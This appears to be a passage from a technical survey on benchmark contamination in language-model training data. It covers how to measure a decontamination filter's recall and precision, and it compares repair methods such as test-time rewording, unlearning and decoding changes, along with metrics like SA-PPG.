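The list of permitted splits addresses the cause of the leak. The n-gram screen probably would not have detected it, because the questions were paraphrased and half of the material was in German. The audit covered only QA-base, while the annealing data included hundreds of billions of tokens of other instruction data. The corrections do not include retraining, so Soofi S's exposure to the questions still makes its scores on all four benchmarks unreliable.

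Publishing the data made the discovery possible. The developers had watched the scores throughout training without noticing the problem. Outsiders with only the weights would have had to rely on behavioural tests, many of which work poorly on paraphrases. With access to the dataset, readers could recognise the questions, and the developers could trace the mistake to one step in a program and find three more cases of it. A company that made the same mistake with private data might never find out, and its GPQA score would stay in the comparison tables.

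## Checking that decontamination worked

Running the same filter again on cleaned data might reveal a file that the first run skipped, but it can't test the filter's rule, because the first run deleted every match in the files it processed. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its 8-gram filter will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items, so a second scan would report zero matches whether the data contained no reworded copies or thousands.

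A proper check estimates the decontamination filter's recall, the share of real copies that it removes, and its precision, the share of its removals that are real copies. The number of deletions alone is not enough to estimate either.

### Planting altered copies

The most direct way to measure the filter's recall is to plant altered copies of test problems in a spare copy of the corpus, run the whole pipeline on it, and count how many the filter removes. If it removes 170 of 200 planted copies, the estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%.

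An average like this can hide a serious weakness, so the tester should report each kind of copy separately. The 170 might break down like this:

| Planted copy | Removed | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Numbers changed | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
| Reworded | 42 of 50 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Translated | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |

The overall figure also depends on the mix of copies the tester planted. If 70% of the real copies in the corpus were verbatim and 10% were of each other kind, this filter would remove about 94% of them. If half were reworded and half translated, it would remove 72%.

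The tester has to decide beforehand how to treat problems whose numbers have been changed. A developer who considers such problems legitimate practice material should count those 48 deletions as mistakes, which leaves a recall of 122 out of 150, or 81%.

No one seems to have published an audit of this kind on a full training corpus. The closest is the test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, but it used labelled pairs and so avoided the harder task of finding a copy among millions of documents. Their procedure also had a language model reword a question until a check such as n-gram overlap no longer flagged it, so the 10-gram method's F1 score of 0 was largely a result of how the rewordings were selected. An audit should plant rewordings without screening them first, so that they include ones the filter catches easily.

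### Searching the cleaned data by another method

A developer who filtered with n-grams can search the remaining training data by meaning. Suppose the developer retrieves the 10 nearest passages for each of 500 test problems, reads a random 300 of these 5,000 passages and finds no copies. If a fraction *r* of the passages were copies, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − *r*)^300. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the retrieved passages are copies. For any sample with no copies, 3 divided by the sample size gives nearly the same bound.

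Even so, up to about 50 of the 5,000 matches could be copies, and these could affect 50 of the 500 test problems. The bound also covers only passages that the search ranked close to a test problem. A translation that the embedding model handles badly, or a solution without its question, may never enter the pool. Reading random documents from the whole corpus would avoid this bias, but the resulting bound would be too weak to be useful. In a corpus of 100 million documents, almost a million could still be contaminated even if 300 randomly chosen ones were all clean.

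*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's developers built an n-gram filter called decon and adjusted its threshold after reading many matches. They concentrated on mid-training data. Spiesberger and colleagues then ran a second search of Olmo 3's data, this time by meaning, and found the many duplicates described earlier.

They also ran reproductions of several developers' filters on the confirmed duplicates. The best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6%. These figures probably understate recall over all copies, because earlier filtering may already have removed the easy ones and the definition of a duplicate was broad. But they show how much can remain after a standard filter.

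Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contains verbatim ZebraLogic puzzles. An n-gram filter should catch exact copies, so the data was probably never filtered against ZebraLogic. A second search can therefore reveal data that was never checked against a benchmark, as well as a weak matching rule.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines a data filter with a test of the trained model. The filter used two similarity measures and a language-model judge to remove 20,671 post-training samples, about 0.09% of the total. These matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of those in the 30 benchmarks checked. The test, CoDeC, doesn't depend on the filter's matching rule, but it can react to legitimate practice as well as to leaks.

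### Reading what the filter deleted

Reading a random sample of deletions gives an estimate of precision. Each benchmark and dataset should have its own sample. In *K2-Horizon*'s log, for example, two benchmarks account for most of the matches, so a simple random sample of 100 would contain only about 15 from all the others.

*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) presents a synthetic corpus of 159.6 million science and mathematics documents. Its developers read 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found that all were false. They confirmed 17 contaminated documents across all benchmarks and concluded that their scores are trustworthy. That conclusion is too strong, because reading the matches cannot reveal what the n-gram search missed, and text written by a language model may well contain reworded test problems.

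Precision measured on one collection doesn't carry over to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the standard formula:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of real copies among the items checked, *R* is recall and *F* is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags. A filter with 85% recall that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items has a precision of 99% if half the items are real copies, but 8% if one in a thousand is.

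*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) is the most thorough published check. It compares eight removal rules on 16 open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, which hold 1.67 million items in total. The benchmarks include GSM8K, MATH-500 and three years of AIME. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without seeing the rules' results. Xin also drew 80 training problems with at least one possible match and had every possible match reviewed, since a training problem that doesn't match one test problem may be a copy of another.

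The table shows six of the rules. Precision and recall are measured on three collections that Xin kept separate from the data used to choose a threshold. The similarity rules also remove anything the n-gram rule catches.

| Rule | Items removed in total | Precision | Recall | False removals in the 80-item sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82 | 100% | 7% | None removed |
| Exact or n-gram match | 1,021 | 70% | 30% | 1 of 4 |
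| Cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 1,491 | 82% | 63% | 1 of 5 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 2,720 | 67% | 88% | 3 of 7 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 16% | 99% | 52 of 59 |
| Language-model judge for unclear cases | 1,314 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 6 |

The judge did best on the two measures together. But recall here is the share of copies caught among the pairs that the initial search found, so copies that the search missed don't count against any rule. Recall at a threshold of 0.80 is 99% largely because the search used the same threshold to select candidates. Six removals, with no confirmed errors and one unresolved case, are too few to show that the judge rarely makes mistakes.

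Similarity thresholds don't transfer well. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of their sampled programming pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, while most of the problems Xin removed at a threshold of 0.80 were not. Spiesberger and colleagues used a different embedding model and counted more general problems as duplicates, whereas Xin counted a problem with changed numbers as distinct. A developer should therefore calibrate the threshold on labelled pairs from the collection being cleaned.

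Even the loosest rule removed less than 1% of the data. Xin trained no models, so the audit doesn't show whether losing those problems would matter. If they are easy to replace, a developer may reasonably accept many false removals in exchange for higher recall.

### Training with and without the filter

A developer with the budget can train small models on the data with and without decontamination and compare their scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model. When the overlaps it had detected with MMLU and HellaSwag were removed, the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% and the HellaSwag score from 77.9% to 78.4%. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025), decontamination slightly lowered English scores but made little difference to the French models trained on the paper's selected data.

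Comparisons like these measure the effect of what the filter removed. Any copies it missed are in both training sets, so equal scores could equally mean that the corpus was clean to begin with or that the filter missed nearly everything. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed 13-gram overlap from the training data and the test sets, and concludes that contamination cannot explain its selection method's advantage. That conclusion holds only for overlap that a 13-gram search can find.

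Testing both models on new problems as well makes the comparison more informative. Suppose the scores are:

| Training data | Old benchmark | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 36% | 34% |

Filtering lowered the model's score by 1 point on the new problems, perhaps because it removed useful text, and by 4 points on the old ones. The additional 3-point drop probably came from removing leaked problems. The filtered model still scores 2 points higher on the old problems than on the new ones, which may be because the filter missed some copies or because the old problems are slightly easier.

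All of these differences could also be due to chance. With 1,000 problems in each set and independent errors, the 3-point figure has a standard error of about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs, so a developer would need several runs. Finding no effect in a small model is weak evidence about a large one, which can memorise from fewer copies. No published comparison of this kind seems to use both old and new mathematics problems.

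Reworded copies can also raise scores on problems that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four reworded versions of each of 125 questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. After ten passes, these models scored 13 to 17 points higher than clean ones on the 125 questions, and 10 to 11 points higher on another 125. Gains that spread this way would shrink the gap between old and new problems of the same style. The team therefore recommends adding, as a control, a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

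### Rewording questions at test time

If a model has already trained on test problems, a tester can try to correct for this during the evaluation. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Min-K% to flag questions the model has probably seen. GPT-4 then rewrites those questions, up to three times if the detector keeps flagging them. For GSM8K, it changes the story but keeps the numbers and the calculation. For MMLU, it rewords the question and the options.

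To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on half of each test set. The table shows its accuracy in percent. The MMLU figures for leaked questions come from a sample of 850.

| Questions | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked, original wording | 40.1 | 87.5 |
| Leaked, flagged questions reworded | 30.9 | 70.9 |
| Leaked, all questions reworded | 28.8 | 61.3 |
| Not leaked | 18.6 | 53.6 |

The paper reports that rewording the flagged questions reduced the inflated scores by 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU, or 9.2 and 16.6 percentage points. This closed only 43% of the gap between leaked and unleaked questions on GSM8K and 49% on MMLU, partly because the detector flagged only 62.7% of the leaked GSM8K questions and 79.4% of the leaked MMLU questions. Rewriting every question helped, but a large gap remained.

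Rewriting the questions did not seem to make them much harder. The original Llama 2, without the added leak, scored 12.6% on GSM8K before the rewrite and 13.3% after, and its MMLU score fell from 45.7% to 44.0%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on two released models. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 79.8% to 75.6% on GSM8K and from 73.3% to 68.4% on MMLU. Mistral 7B's fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on MMLU but only from 41.7% to 41.4% on GSM8K, where the detector had flagged 0.1% of the questions, leaving almost nothing to rewrite. Dekoninck and colleagues found signs that Mistral's GSM8K score was inflated, so the detector may well have missed contamination.

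As with other altered copies, a drop in the average may only mean that the new questions are harder. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, propose two measures that compare results question by question:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewording.
- Resistance is the share of reworded questions on which the clean model and a contaminated copy get the same result.

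Researchers tested 20 ways of changing benchmarks on ten models and five benchmarks. No method gave significantly higher resistance to contamination than the unchanged benchmark on all five. On GSM8K with mild contamination, the unchanged questions had a resistance of 0.748. The rewording method of Zhu and colleagues raised it to 0.768, but its fidelity was 0.811, meaning the clean model's result changed on about a fifth of the questions. Writing new questions based on the old ones gave much higher resistance on the two benchmarks where they tried it, but fidelity was between 0.66 and 0.77.

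Resistance may overstate the harm from leaked questions. The team made the contaminated copies by fine-tuning, which can change a model's answers by training it on that type of question as well as by exposing it to the exact questions in the benchmark. Comparing the copies with a model fine-tuned on similar questions from outside the benchmark would separate the two effects.

### Unlearning and corrected probabilities

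Unlearning trains a model further to weaken what it memorised. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026, *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*) first estimate which answers are memorised. They train five copies of the contaminated model with different random seeds, which also changes the order of the data. If the probability of the correct answer differs between copies, the model probably memorised it, whereas if all the copies give it a high probability, the question is probably just easy.

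The method multiplies the correct answer's probability by 1 − 2*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation across the copies, and divides the remaining probability proportionally among the other options. With *σ* = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.54. A tester can apply this correction directly to the output or use the corrected probabilities as targets for unlearning.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on a multiple-choice version of MATH, half of which had leaked. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on the leaked questions are from a clean model's. A value of 0 means the probabilities are identical. The reference-model method comes from *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) and corrects the model during testing.

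| Method | Leaked half | Other half | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 55.3% | Not given | 0 |
| Contaminated model, no repair | 77.4% | 54.6% | 1.03 |
| Reworded questions with shuffled options | 58.5% | 54.4% | 1.26 |
| Reference-model method | 59.2% | 43.6% | 0.40 |
| Corrected probabilities | 56.8% | 36.1% | 0.37 |
| Unlearning | 65.3% | 47.8% | 0.37 |

Rewording and shuffling brought the average on the leaked half close to the clean model's average, but moved the individual probabilities further from the clean model's. Shuffling probably caused much of that change, because the model's probabilities changed about as much on the half that had not leaked.

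Correcting the probabilities almost restored the score on the leaked half but lowered the score on the other half by 18.5 points. The corrected score averages 46.5% over both halves, whereas a model without the leak would score about 55%. The correction uses the answer key and can only make correct answers less likely, so it inevitably lowers scores on questions the model solved without relying on the leak. Unlearning did less damage but left a 10-point gap. Both methods also need five differently trained copies of the model, which outsiders rarely have.

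### Changing how the model generates answers

Other repairs change how a model picks its next token. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that the usual test of these repairs is misleading. The test compares the repaired model's average score with a clean model's and treats a small gap as success. Suppose a clean model solves each of two questions half the time, while a repaired model always solves one and never solves the other. Both average 50%, so the gap is zero, but the repaired model's success rate differs from the clean model's on both questions.

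Their alternative, the Stratified Aggregate of Per-question Probability Gaps (SA-PPG), works as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question from both models and calculate the share that are correct.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two shares for each question.
3. Group the questions by how often the clean model solves them, in 50 equal bands from 0% to 100%.
4. Average the differences within each band, then average across the bands that contain questions.

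The grouping prevents a weak clean model from distorting the result. Because the clean Llama 2 rarely solved most questions, a repair that made the model fail every question would have an ungrouped average difference of 21.9 points, better than the 37.9 points with no repair. With grouping, the same repair scores 49.0, the worst result of any method.

Hou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and then applied four decontamination methods. The table gives both measures in percentage points, and lower values are better.

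| Repair | What it does | Gap between averages | SA-PPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| TED | Discards sampled answers that closely resemble the greedy one | 28.1 | 32.5 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | Suppresses neurons linked to memorisation | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| LNE-blocking | Estimates contamination for each question and adjusts suppression to match | 2.4 | 29.3 |
| RailCap | Steers samples away from the greedy answer as the model writes | 7.3 | 19.1 |

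LNE-blocking looks nearly perfect when judged by average scores, but hardly better than no repair when judged by SA-PPG. It left some questions too easy and made others too hard. In the ungrouped comparison, these errors averaged 10.4 and 8.4 points respectively, so they mostly cancelled out. Someone who needs only an average score might accept this, but the errors could easily stop cancelling out if the share of leaked questions were different. That share was half in this experiment and is usually unknown.

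RailCap, the team's own method, first records the model's greedy answer, which a contaminated model tends to repeat on leaked questions. Whenever the last four tokens of a new sample match part of that answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the answer's next token to that of the second most likely token. It had the lowest SA-PPG for all three models under both verbatim and paraphrased leaks, but on Llama 2 with the verbatim leak, well over half of the original error remained.

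Even a perfect repair would show some measured error, because sampling adds noise. Two batches of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by an average of 4.1 points per question. The contaminated model also trained for longer than the clean one, so part of the measured error may come from the extra training rather than the leak.

SA-PPG requires a clean version of the same model, which testers of a released model almost never have. They can use SA-PPG to choose between repairs in controlled experiments, but not to confirm that a repair worked on the model they need to score. For that model, a score on new problems is safer than one from a repaired run on the old problems.
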